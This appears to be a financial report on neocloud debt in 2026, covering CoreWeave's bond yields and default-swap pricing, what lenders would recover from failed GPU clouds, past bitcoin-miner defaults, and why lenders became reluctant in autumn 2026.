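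The new rent could fall within a wide range. An operator will accept any price that more than covers the cost of keeping the machines on, since idle machines earn nothing. A large customer will pay no more than the cost of providing the computing power itself, with some allowance for speed and risk. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and CoreWeave also lists it as a competitor. If hyperscalers were the only customers large enough to take over a failed neocloud's chips, they could push the rent toward the bottom of the range.

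For these reasons, lenders would often do better to take over the vehicle through their share pledge and hire a new operator, so that the customer could keep its machines. The experts Kulp interviewed expected a failed neocloud to go through this sort of ordinary restructuring, with new owners and perhaps new prices, and expected most customers to notice little.

Lenders can most easily bring in a new operator when only one neocloud fails, because of its own mistakes, and its competitors have staff and money to spare. If several failed at once, their lenders would compete for the same few operators, and many of those operators might be unable to borrow.

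### Whether a powered site is worth more than the chips

Feeley expects most of the recoverable value to be in sites with electricity. Nvidia makes more GPUs every quarter, he argues, but a new grid connection takes years. Half of the US power projects that opened in 2025 took more than 61 months to go from connection request to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab figures he cites. Those projects were power plants, but utilities were quoting data centers a similar wait of four to seven years in June 2026.

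He also points to Nvidia's guarantees of up to $105 billion on OpenAI's leases in Ohio, which Nvidia described as a way to secure land, power and buildings. The guarantees show that sites were scarce enough to hold back chip sales, but not what a site would sell for after a slump, when fewer companies would be trying to install chips.

The main difficulty for lenders is that the failed neocloud may not own its site. In Ward County, Nscale rents its space from Ionic Digital, which would keep the building and its power connection if Nscale failed. A vehicle's lenders would have the servers and, at best, a right to take over the lease. The lease can be valuable if rents for powered space have risen since the tenant signed it. But a tenant in Chapter 11 has only about seven months to decide whether to keep a lease on business premises, unless the landlord agrees to wait, and must pay rent in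 the meantime.

Lenders to a neocloud that owns its sites, as IREN does, could recover more, but only if their lien covers the land and power. A lender with a lien on only the GPUs would have no security in the site, which might already be mortgaged to another lender.

Feeley compares neoclouds with Global Crossing, a telecom company that spent more than $15 billion on a fiber-optic network and went bankrupt in 2002. In December 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company that emerged from bankruptcy. That price valued the whole business at about $407 million, less than 3% of what the network had cost. Feeley uses this to show that patient buyers can do well, but the example is discouraging for lenders. The company's roughly $11 billion of debt and preferred stock had shrunk to $200 million, even though its cables carried traffic for years afterwards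 and lasted far longer than GPUs do. Too many companies had laid fiber at once, and powered sites will likewise protect lenders only as long as they remain scarce.

Feeley wrote in October that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his mind about the chips, but that he did not see one. SemiAnalysis's contract prices and Ornn's data show rents rose during 2026, although the index Feeley used was still flat in March.

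### Earlier defaults

Bitcoin miners borrowed heavily against their machines in 2021. Bitcoin's price then fell about 70% in a year, and the machines lost value with it. In August 2022, when the market was already full of mining machines, the miner Stronghold Digital agreed to hand about 26,000 to its lender, NYDIG, which cancelled about $67 million of debt in return.

Iris Energy, now called IREN, had borrowed through special-purpose vehicles. In November 2022 it told investors that two of these vehicles' machines were bringing in about $2 million a month, while the loan payments were about $7 million. That is a coverage ratio of 0.29, compared with the 1.35 CoreWeave's lenders require. The vehicles defaulted on roughly $103 million. Iris said the lender had no recourse to the rest of the group, so it let the vehicles fail and switched off their machines. NYDIG, again the lender, went to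 court to recover more.

Iris, the parent company, kept its data centers and power connections, which later became valuable. It installed GPUs at some of the sites and signed the $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. The equipment lender was left with aging machines and nowhere to run them. CoreWeave's guarantees on its later loans would make it much harder for the company to keep its assets and leave lenders with the loss. GPU loans are also backed by customer contracts, unlike the mining loans.

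Some creditors of bankrupt miners did own a share of the sites. Celsius, a crypto lender with its own mining business, failed in 2022, and its creditors received shares in Ionic Digital, the new company that took over the mines. One of those mines is the Ward County site that Nscale now leases. The creditors had to wait until 2025 for that lease, which depended on an AI boom that few people could have counted on in 2022.

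Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept mining throughout the case. It emerged in January 2024 and within months agreed to house CoreWeave's GPUs.

The Financial Times reported in March 2025, shortly before CoreWeave went public, that the company had committed technical defaults on a $7.6 billion loan led by Blackstone, meaning it had breached conditions of the loan but had not missed a payment. The lenders waived the breaches and changed the terms, and CoreWeave kept its chips.

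## What did neoclouds pay to borrow in 2026?

Borrowing became cheaper for neoclouds and their landlords in the first half of 2026 and much more expensive in the second. In June, the landlord Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at a yield of about 7% to pay for a North Dakota data center that CoreWeave rents. In November 2025, investors had demanded 10% on a bond for another building leased to CoreWeave, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). On $1.59 billion, the difference is about $48 million a year.

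Applied Digital owes the money, although Stan's title credits CoreWeave with the saving. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that CoreWeave sold its own unsecured notes that month, due in July 2032, with a yield of 9.675%.

By September, investors also wanted a higher yield on debt for a CoreWeave building. Companies linked to the investment firm Blue Owl sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds for a data center near Richmond, Virginia, which CoreWeave has agreed to rent in full for 15 years. *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the yield as 9.25%, about 2.7 points above the average for bonds with the same rating. The rating agency S&P named the reliance on a single junk-rated tenant as a key risk. The landlord and site differ from those in June, so greater caution about CoreWeave may not explain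 all of the increase.

### The fall in October

On Tuesday, 13 October, all of CoreWeave's senior notes closed at their highest yields since they were issued, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The next day, the July 2032 notes traded at a yield of 15.08% and an issue due in 2031 at 15.21%. Both yields were slightly more than 10 percentage points above those on US Treasury bonds of similar maturity, the gap at which investors conventionally call a bond "distressed".

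CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% on the Wednesday, their worst day since February (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff in a memo that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of technology company and act irrationally. The selling continued. Over the five trading days to 16 October, the shares lost more than a quarter of their value, and the yield on a CoreWeave bond due in October 2031 briefly passed 16% (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins*).

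Other risky borrowers were also paying more, but their average yield had risen far less than CoreWeave's yields. The average yield on US high-yield bonds reached 8.41% on 14 October, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). On one widely used index, the yield rose from 6.44% on 22 January (YCharts' *US High Yield Master II Effective Yield*) to 8.21% on 20 October (EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025*, 2026). That rise of less than 1.8 points took nine months, while the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 notes rose 5.4 points in four months.

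CoreWeave's bonds also did worse than the industry average. The average data-center junk bond fell from $101 in June to nearly $95 in mid-October, while CoreWeave's 2032 notes fell to about $80.

Other neoclouds paid more too. Volta Infrastructure, an AI cloud start-up, wanted a $5 billion loan. Its lenders first discussed a yield of 11%, then reworked the deal and settled on a higher yield. By 26 October, Nebius's bonds due in 2034 and CoreWeave's due in 2033 had fallen to record lows, according to Reuters.

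### From November to early December

CoreWeave's bonds fell further in November. The table shows the price and yield of its 2032 notes since their sale. Figures marked "about" are calculated, either the yield from the reported price or the price from the reported yield.

| Date | Price per $100 of notes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| June, at sale | About $99.80 | 9.675% |
| 14 October | About $80 | 15.08% |
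| 6 November | Under about $77 | Above 16% |
| Late November, lowest price | $71.75 | About 17.8% |
| 3 December | $79.25 | About 15.3% |

The November yield comes from a CNBC report that Owen (2026) summarizes in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*. The last two prices come from 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), a Chinese report on CoreWeave's newest loan.

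The yield is much higher than the interest rate CoreWeave pays because the bond sold for less than the $100 CoreWeave repays in July 2032. A buyer who paid $79.25 on 3 December receives $9.625 of interest a year, a 12.1% return on the purchase price. The $20.75 gain at repayment adds about three points a year.

Another CoreWeave bond, which pays 9% and is due in 2031, yielded 18% on 25 November, according to *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026). General interest rates do not explain the increase since October, because the ten-year Treasury yield briefly exceeded 5.30% on 14 October but was down to 4.921% on 27 November, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

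The CoreWeave bond yielded 18%, about 13 percentage points more than Treasuries. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) puts the same gap at just over 12 points for bonds rated CCC, the bottom tier of the junk market. So investors were pricing CoreWeave's unsecured debt like that of the weakest companies that still sell bonds. The gap for investment-grade bonds had risen by only 0.11 points during the autumn's fall in share prices.

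The same week, banks were preparing a loan for CoreWeave that would pay for Meta's GPUs at a data center in Dalton, Georgia. CoreWeave had told investors to expect a yield of 7 to 7.5% (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). Investors placed more than $10 billion in orders for the $4.35 billion loan, and the banks cut the spread from 3.25 to 3.00 percentage points. They sold the loan at 98.75 cents on the dollar, so CoreWeave raised about $54 million less than it must repay.

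CoreWeave's 2032 notes recovered that week to roughly their mid-October price, and its shares closed at $54.62 on 3 December, 46% above their 25 November low of $37.40. Its unsecured debt still yielded more than 15%.

### Coupons, yields and spreads

News reports quote three kinds of price for neocloud debt, often without saying which. The three are the trading yield, the floating spread over SOFR, and the coupon. The coupon is the interest a company pays on a bond's face value, and the company fixes it on the day of sale.

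| Debt | Sold | Coupon | Yield in later trading | Floating spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave notes due 2031 | July 2025 | 9% | 18% (25 November 2026) | |
| CoreWeave notes due 2032 | June 2026 | 9.625% | 15.08% (14 October), about 15.3% (3 December) | |
| CoreWeave convertible | April 2026 | 1.75% | | |
| CoreWeave convertible | September 2026 | 2.875% | | |
| CoreWeave DDTL 4.0, reportedly for Meta | March 2026 | | | 2.25 points |
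| CoreWeave DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | | | 4.50 points |
| CoreWeave DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | | | 5.50 points |
| Nebius loan | Reported September 2026 | | | 2.50 points |
| CoreWeave loan for Meta's GPUs | December 2026 | | | 3.00 points |

The Nebius spread comes from Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%*. As with CoreWeave and Nscale, comparing two neoclouds' spreads can be misleading unless their loans depend on similar customers.

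The Federal Reserve kept its policy rate between 3.75% and 4% on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *ICE BofA BBB Corporate Index Yield Stood at 6.03% on Oct. 27* (2026), and SOFR stays close to that range. The August loan therefore cost CoreWeave about 9.4% a year and the December loan about 6.9%, not counting the discounts at which the banks sold them. The low coupons on the convertibles leave out what shareholders give up if the share price rises.

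### What a higher trading yield changes

CoreWeave owes 9.625% interest on its $1.25 billion of 2032 notes, or about $120 million a year, until July 2032. That amount did not change when the notes' yield rose to 15%. Investors who bought the notes in June and sold at $71.75 in late November lost 28% of the purchase price, before counting a few months' interest.

The trading yield matters when CoreWeave wants to borrow more. An investor who can buy its existing notes at a 15% yield will not buy new ones that pay 10%. If CoreWeave sold another $1.25 billion of unsecured notes at 15%, it would pay $188 million a year in interest, $67 million more than on the June notes. It would probably have to offer slightly more than 15%, since buyers usually want a higher yield to take a large new issue.

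The same applies when a company has to replace debt that is falling due. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates". A company with fixed-rate debt and no repayments for several years can wait for yields to fall, but one with a large repayment next spring has to pay whatever investors ask by then or find the money elsewhere.

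At a high enough yield, borrowing stops even if some investors would still lend. At 15%, for example, the yearly payments on the hypothetical block of GPUs from the first section would exceed the cash it brings in. By mid-October, investors thought CoreWeave "likely can't issue more unsecured bonds", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

Low bond prices let a borrower retire debt for less than it owes. At December's price, CoreWeave could cancel $100 million of its 2032 notes by buying them for $79 million. But that takes spare cash, which a neocloud that is still building rarely has.

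The interest on CoreWeave's existing floating-rate loans rises with the Federal Reserve's rate, except where the borrower has hedged, and does not depend on investors' confidence in the company. In late November, investors expected the Fed to raise its rate in December.

### How CoreWeave's average rate fell

On 15 October, the day after CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "their cost of capital is actually decreasing". Nvidia owns CoreWeave shares and sells it chips, so Huang had a reason to reassure investors. But CoreWeave's accounts gave him some support. Cape Fear Advisors found that the average effective interest rate on its debt fell from 9.49% at the end of December 2025 to 8.41% at the end of June 2026. (The average high-yield bond also yielded 8.41% on 14 October. That figure covers hundreds of companies on a different date, and the match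 is a coincidence.)

Yet CoreWeave paid more whenever it sold the same kind of debt a second time in 2026. The spread on its loans with a full parent guarantee rose by one percentage point between May and August, and the coupon on its convertible bonds rose by slightly more between April and September. The cost of the Meta loans also rose, by 0.75 points between March and December.

The average can fall at the same time. For example, a hypothetical company starts with $10 billion of debt at 9.5% and borrows another $5 billion at each step.

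| New debt | Rate on the new debt | Total debt | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | $10 billion | 9.50% |
| Loan with a strong customer | 6.25% | $15 billion | 8.42% |
| Second loan of the same kind | 7.25% | $20 billion | 8.13% |
| Unsecured notes | 15% | $25 billion | 9.50% |

The second loan costs a percentage point more than the first, but it lowers the company's average interest rate because 7.25% is less than the existing average of 8.42%. The average falls whenever new debt costs less than existing debt, even if rates on new loans are rising. It only starts to rise when the company runs out of strong customers to borrow against and has to sell unsecured notes.

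CoreWeave's average borrowing rate fell in the first half of 2026 because it paid down older loans that cost 15% and 11%, and added a convertible bond with an effective rate of about 2% and a loan at about 7% backed by an investment-grade customer. Ehsan gives the average at the end of September as 7.9%. December's loan cost CoreWeave more than March's, but at roughly 7% it should still lower that average.

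The paired deals are not perfect matches. The customer contracts behind the August loan were shorter than those behind the May loan, and the coupon on a convertible depends partly on how attractive the right to buy the shares is. The two Meta loans are the closest comparison, since both run for about six years and have an investment-grade rating. The extra 0.75 percentage points on $4.35 billion add about $33 million in interest over a full year.

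Huang's remark described the interest on CoreWeave's existing debt well, but it was a poor guide to what CoreWeave would have to pay to raise money in mid-October. CoreWeave was replacing expensive kinds of debt with cheaper ones, so a typical new dollar of debt might cost less than it did a year earlier, but it could keep doing this only while it had contracts with customers like Meta to borrow against. Shareholders' money is also part of a company's cost of capital, and it had become more expensive as CoreWeave's share price fell.

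### What the default swaps implied

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. On 15 October, five-year protection on CoreWeave's debt cost nearly 1,100 basis points, or 11% of the insured amount a year.

At that price, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $1.1 million a year. (For risky borrowers, the buyer usually pays part of this upfront.) Traders conventionally assume that bonds will be worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default, so the seller would pay $6 million. The premiums equal the expected payout if CoreWeave has an 18.3% risk of default each year, because 18.3% of $6 million is $1.1 million.

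The usual formula extends this to several years:

P = 1 − exp(−sT / (1 − R))

P is the chance of default within T years, s is the yearly premium and R is the share of the debt that creditors recover. Dividing s by 1 − R gives a yearly risk of 18.3%, which adds up to 0.917 over five years. The chance that the company survives all five years is exp(−0.917), or 40%, so the chance of default is 60%. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and ignores the interest that either side could earn on its money.

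| Yearly premium | 40% recovery | 20% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (mid-October) | 60% | 50% |
| 13.14% (late November) | 67% | 56% |

Ehsan reports a record spread of 13.14% and cites S&P Global Market Intelligence figures that imply a 68% chance of default, close to the 67% in the table. Ehsan also cites another measure that gives a chance above 70%. In the week to 3 December, the spread fell by more than two points but was still over twice its June level. If it fell from near the record, the implied chance of default fell to about 60%.

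The implied chance of default depends on the recovery rate, which nobody knows. If creditors recover less, the seller loses more in each default, so the same premium implies a lower chance of default. A recovery of 20% is plausible for CoreWeave's bondholders, because the lenders to its vehicles have first claim on the GPUs and many of them also hold CoreWeave's guarantee. Assuming a 20% recovery lowers October's figure from 60% to 50%.

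Even with the right recovery rate, the formula would probably overstate how often companies in CoreWeave's position default. It treats the whole premium as payment for expected losses, but sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk. If every seller believed CoreWeave had a 40% chance of defaulting within five years, a premium of 6.1% would cover their expected losses at 40% recovery. But they might still refuse to sell for less than 11%, and the formula would then give a 60% chance of default.

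Sellers of protection against a CoreWeave default have good reasons to ask for so much extra. CoreWeave would be most likely to default in an AI slump, when the seller's technology shares and other data center loans would also be losing value. Spreading the money across several neoclouds would not help much, since they could all get into trouble together. Banks and funds that have already lent to CoreWeave want protection, and so do investors who want to bet against AI. If many people want to buy and few want to sell, the premium rises without any change in CoreWeave's finances.

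CoreWeave's true chance of default could be well below 60% and still be far higher than that of most companies that sell bonds. In past credit cycles, premiums have overstated defaults by a large multiple for very safe companies but by much less for weak ones, because expected losses make up more of a weak company's premium. A default would not necessarily close CoreWeave. The swaps would pay out if it missed a bond payment or filed for bankruptcy, but a company can keep operating in bankruptcy, as Core Scientific did.

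## Why did lenders become reluctant in autumn 2026?

Lenders became reluctant because interest rates had risen for all borrowers, AI companies had already borrowed enormous sums, many data centers were late, and banks still held loans they had meant to sell. Weak demand for computing power was not the reason. GPU rents were higher in October 2026 than in January, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that demand from neoclouds was "off the charts" while capital was scarce, according to Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*.

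### Higher interest rates

The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, the benchmark for long-term borrowing in dollars, rose from 1% to more than 5% over about five years. In *When do bond yields become too high?*, Labia (2026) warned in early September that a decisive move above 5% could halt AI projects. By the end of that month, investors expected nearly four more rate increases from the Federal Reserve. Morgan Stanley's economists expected only two, according to 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*, a Chinese summary of the bank's research.

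Landlords felt the rise more than neoclouds did. Suppose a landlord borrows $1 billion against a finished building, pays only interest, and has a long lease that leaves $75 million a year after other costs. At 5% interest it keeps $25 million, at 7% it keeps $5 million, and at 8% it loses $5 million. In a Bloomberg report of 28 October, Morgan Stanley strategist Carolyn Campbell said that such bonds become much harder to issue as the borrowing cost nears 8%.

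An interest rate increase from 5% to 7% raises that landlord's payments by 40%. On the hypothetical $70 million GPU loan from the earlier sections, the same two-point increase, from 9% to 11%, raises payments by only 5%, because most of each payment is principal. Higher rates therefore hurt neoclouds mainly through their unsecured debt and through landlords who cannot afford to build for them.

Yields on safer debt give a rough idea of how much general interest rates added to the cost of neoclouds' bonds.

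| Debt | Period | Earlier yield | Later yield | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated data-center bonds | Early 2026 to October | Under 5% | Nearly 7% | About 2 points |
| Investment-grade technology bonds | Year to late October | About 4.6% | About 6% | 1.4 points |
| US high-yield bonds | 22 January to 20 October | 6.44% | 8.21% | 1.8 points |
| CoreWeave's 2032 notes | June to 14 October | 9.675% | 15.08% | 5.4 points |

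If CoreWeave's yield had risen only as much as the high-yield average, it would have reached about 11.4%. The other 3.6 points, two-thirds of the increase, were extra compensation for the risk of lending to CoreWeave or to its industry. Those 3.6 points would add $45 million to the annual interest on $1.25 billion of new notes.

Interest rates probably explain less than the remaining third. The high-yield average started rising five months before CoreWeave sold the notes, and part of that rise was payment for risk. Treasury yields were lower by late November, so general rates don't directly explain any of the further increase by then. They may have contributed indirectly, since a company that must refinance at higher rates is more likely to default.

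Rising rates also reduced the money available. Investment-grade bonds had lost 3% in 2026 by the end of September, even after counting interest. Morgan Stanley considered that loss big enough to cause large withdrawals from bond funds. A fund that has to pay departing investors sells bonds and has little cash to buy new ones.

### A record amount of debt

*Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI-related borrowing worldwide fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The fall looks less dramatic beside the other months. The table combines the later Morgan Stanley figures with the total to the end of May from Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). The figure for July and August is the remainder after subtracting the other months.

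| Period | AI-related debt issued | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $216 billion | $18 billion |
| January to May 2026 | $236 billion | $47 billion |
| June 2026 | $113 billion | $113 billion |
| July and August 2026 | About $94 billion | About $47 billion |
| September 2026 | $23 billion | $23 billion |

June was exceptional. September was about half as busy as a typical month earlier in 2026, but still busier than an average month in 2025. One other month in 2026 was even quieter, when nobody was talking about a credit freeze.

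Morgan Stanley called September "a pause, not an ebb" and denied that capital had run out. It gave three reasons: companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, new data centers faced political and regulatory obstacles, and the jump in interest rates was forcing some borrowers to renegotiate their deals. The first reason fits the hyperscalers well. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had sold about $132 billion of investment-grade bonds in the US market, roughly 25 times as much as a year earlier, and could wait to borrow more. No AI company sold an investment-grade bond in the US market in September, though Amazon raised £4.25 billion in sterling.

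Neoclouds could not wait as easily, and conditions for weaker borrowers got worse in October. AI companies had raised about $14 billion of high-yield bonds and similar loans in September, including about $10 billion for the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In October they raised $5 billion, according to 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷，大摩警告新交易门槛抬升，“新云”债券波动或加剧* (2026). All of it went to one neocloud, Volta. In September, Morgan Stanley had expected total AI borrowing to pick up in the last quarter. By November it expected this riskier part of the market to stay weak until the end of the year.

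### Investors near their limits

Many funds limit how much they invest in any one company or industry. Suppose a $10 billion fund may put at most 5% of its money into AI infrastructure and already has $500 million invested there. The fund cannot buy a new CoreWeave bond, however high the yield, unless it sells something else in the sector. If many funds sell at once, prices fall.

By autumn 2026 several kinds of lender were near their limits. Bloomberg interviewed more than 30 people involved in data-center financing and quoted the head of technology lending at a large European bank as saying the bank could lend little more to the industry. Months earlier, some insurers that take on part of banks' loan risk had told the broker Willis Towers Watson that they were at or near their maximum.

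The borrowers' dependence on one another made the limits tighter. Six companies, the four hyperscalers plus Oracle and SpaceX, had issued about $254 billion in all currencies by the end of September, more than half of all AI-related debt. Many of the remaining borrowers rely on rent or guarantees from these same companies, so a loan to a neocloud with a Meta contract adds to a lender's exposure to Meta. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, argued that the difficulty might now be finding investors willing to take on more risk tied to the same few supporters, rather than finding an investment-grade company to support a deal.

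Investors also had a reason to wait if they expected the next deal to pay more. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management said banks were happy to offer new deals at higher yields, which lowered the price of bonds investors already owned. CoreWeave's June notes had already lost value this way.

Neoclouds were also competing with other borrowers for money. AI companies' debt in 2026 equaled 68% of the US government's new long-term borrowing, according to a JPMorgan estimate reported in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The government was running large deficits and seeking money from many of the same investors. The two causes are hard to separate completely because heavy AI borrowing may itself have helped push up general interest rates.

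The sums still to come were larger. A paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, projects $10.3 trillion of US investment in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railroad, highway or telecom booms took.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls the problem a "shortage of capital". In August he discussed the danger to the US bond market on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*. Apollo lends to AI companies and can charge more when capital is scarce, but heads of other companies described something similar. Larry Fink of BlackRock said competition for capital was the fiercest of his career, according to Ma, and Hock Tan of Broadcom thought capital could become the biggest constraint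 on AI.

Strong companies that expect a shortage of capital can make it worse by raising money before they need it. Meta said in a filing that it had enough money for its current needs, but that it would be prudent to raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". It planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, which would leave investors with less money for neoclouds that need it now.

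A general shortage of money does not fit all the evidence, though. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in September, investment-grade investors were cautious about AI companies but bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial firms. Those borrowers would have struggled too if money had simply run out.

### Late data centers and doubtful revenue

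Some investors doubted that AI would earn enough to repay its debts. Gartner's forecast of a large revenue gap appeared in the same week as the worst fall in CoreWeave's bonds. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the start-up Reflection AI, told the news site Semafor that businesses might need one or two decades to redesign their operations around AI. A bond due in 2031 would have to be repaid before then. OpenAI was also finding it harder to raise money. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had committed about $11 billion.

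CoreWeave's bonds kept falling into late November, even though results from Anthropic, one of the neoclouds' largest customers, should have reassured lenders. Mills reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter and that it generated more cash than it spent.

Lenders had a more immediate worry about construction. A data center that opens a year late earns no rent that year, however good its tenant. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, collects several estimates of the problem:

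- The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large US projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and considered its count conservative.
- The research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned US data-center capacity was credible.
- More than 1,000 communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year, according to the Financial Times.

These estimates cover the whole industry, and many of the planned data centers may never have had a lender. But one late project alarmed the bond market. In September, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data center it had agreed to lease. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when events beyond its control interfere. The state's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans that summer, and Oracle reserved the right to delay its payments, according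 to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026). Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

The notice left the lease in place but showed lenders that a long lease from an investment-grade company might not produce rent on time. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, noted that a tenant would not want to pay for a building that did not yet exist. If Oracle can refuse to pay, investors who hold its own bonds benefit, but banks that lent money for the building do not.

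Lenders then read other contracts more carefully. One hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had rejected a data-center deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project was more than three months late. A partner at a large law firm had seen contracts that let the computing customer leave after a 180-day delay. These clauses weaken CoreWeave's argument that signed contracts with strong customers make a neocloud safe. A take-or-pay contract protects lenders well once the machines are running, but the customer may be able to leave if the building is late, which is when the neocloud most needs the money.

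### Loans that banks had meant to sell

Banks lend developers the money to start building many data centers and expect to be repaid soon, perhaps within a year. The developer repays the bank by selling bonds to insurers, pension funds and other investors, and the bank can then lend the money again.

This works badly when bond buyers hesitate. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion and promises the developer that five-year bonds will cost no more than 8% a year. If investors want 10%, they will pay only about $924 million for bonds with an 8% coupon, and the bank loses $76 million. It can keep the loan and hope that yields fall, but then it can't lend that money to anyone else.

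Delays in selling loans sharply reduce how much a bank can lend, even if it loses nothing on them. A bank with room for $10 billion of data-center loans could make $120 billion of them a year if it sold each within a month, but only $24 billion if each sale took five months. The European banker interviewed by Bloomberg said that selling a loan or transferring its risk could take five months.

By August, banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Wallstreetcn. About $18 billion of loans for Project Jupiter were among the hardest to sell. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳承岳, 2026) reported that dealers quoted them at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September. Selling all $18 billion at those prices would have cost the lenders between $1.6 billion and $2 billion.

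The same Financial Times report described a loan of about $15 billion for a data center in Hubbard, Texas, which Anthropic was to use. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to replace the loan with bonds soon after the developer, Nexus Data Centers, drew the money. Later in August, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) reported that the investment firm Eagle Point was lending another $1.3 billion and that Google was backing the senior debt, which is repaid first.

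Google's support starts only when the building is finished. Until then, investors bear the risk of delays and extra costs, so the banks expected the bonds to get a junk rating despite Google's excellent credit. The project also includes its own gas power plant to avoid a wait for the Texas grid, so lenders must judge the risks of building both the plant and the data center.

The banks needed buyers for about $15 billion of risky debt just as that market was shrinking. The high-yield AI market raised about $14 billion in September, mostly for SoftBank, and all of October's total went to Volta. The banks therefore cannot have sold the full Texas loan as junk debt in either month. Morgan Stanley described September's slowdown as a pause in its research, but it was leading this loan and so had an interest in a quick recovery.

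A bank with unsold loans to Oracle's landlords can lend less to a neocloud, even if it has no concerns about the neocloud itself. Troubles at one large company's building sites could therefore reduce lending to companies with no connection to them. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, confirmed in October that his bank was tightening credit.

### Shares and stronger borrowers

Stock-market investors became cautious in the same weeks. The data-center company AirTrunk (owned by Blackstone), the developer SB Energy (majority-owned by SoftBank) and the neocloud Firmus all paused or withdrew plans to sell shares to the public within about a week in mid-October, according to Mark (2026), in *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*.

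A cancelled share sale also makes borrowing harder, because shareholders' money absorbs losses before lenders' money does. SB Energy, which had not finished any data centers, needed $174 billion to build what it had promised customers, mostly OpenAI. It hoped for a stock-market value of $50 billion, and even selling shares worth that full amount would have raised less than a third of what it needed. Lenders would have had to provide most of the rest, and they had less protection after the listing was put on hold.

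Investment-grade companies had trouble too. The landlord QTS raised less than it sought. S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative at the end of October because of Meta's negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans. The price of insurance against default rose to record highs for Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta. Some lenders also became more selective about the buildings. KKR, for example, avoided remote data centers that would be hard to use for anything else after a lease ended.

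### Loans that still closed

Some borrowers could still raise very large sums. Microsoft raised $25 billion of debt in the autumn, and SpaceX found buyers for its chip financing. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 26 October, the day after Musk's post, banks announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease from a special-purpose vehicle. That is nearly three times the total AI-related debt issued in September. Bank of America's analysts concluded that capital remained ample for investment-grade companies and for projects that suppliers supported.

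Volta's $5 billion loan is more relevant to neoclouds, because Volta is a start-up without a hyperscaler's income. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that the loan was for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway and included a provision tied to credit ratings. A young neocloud could still borrow billions in October, but Volta was the only AI company to do so in the high-yield market. It paid more than 11%, about three percentage points more than the average junk borrower.

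In November, Morgan Stanley listed three things that would help developers borrow again: paying lenders more for the risk of construction, repaying more of the loan before refinancing, and finding a tenant with better credit. The last two make sense if lenders doubt that a particular borrower will repay, but would do little if lenders had run out of money.

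## Which firms were most exposed?

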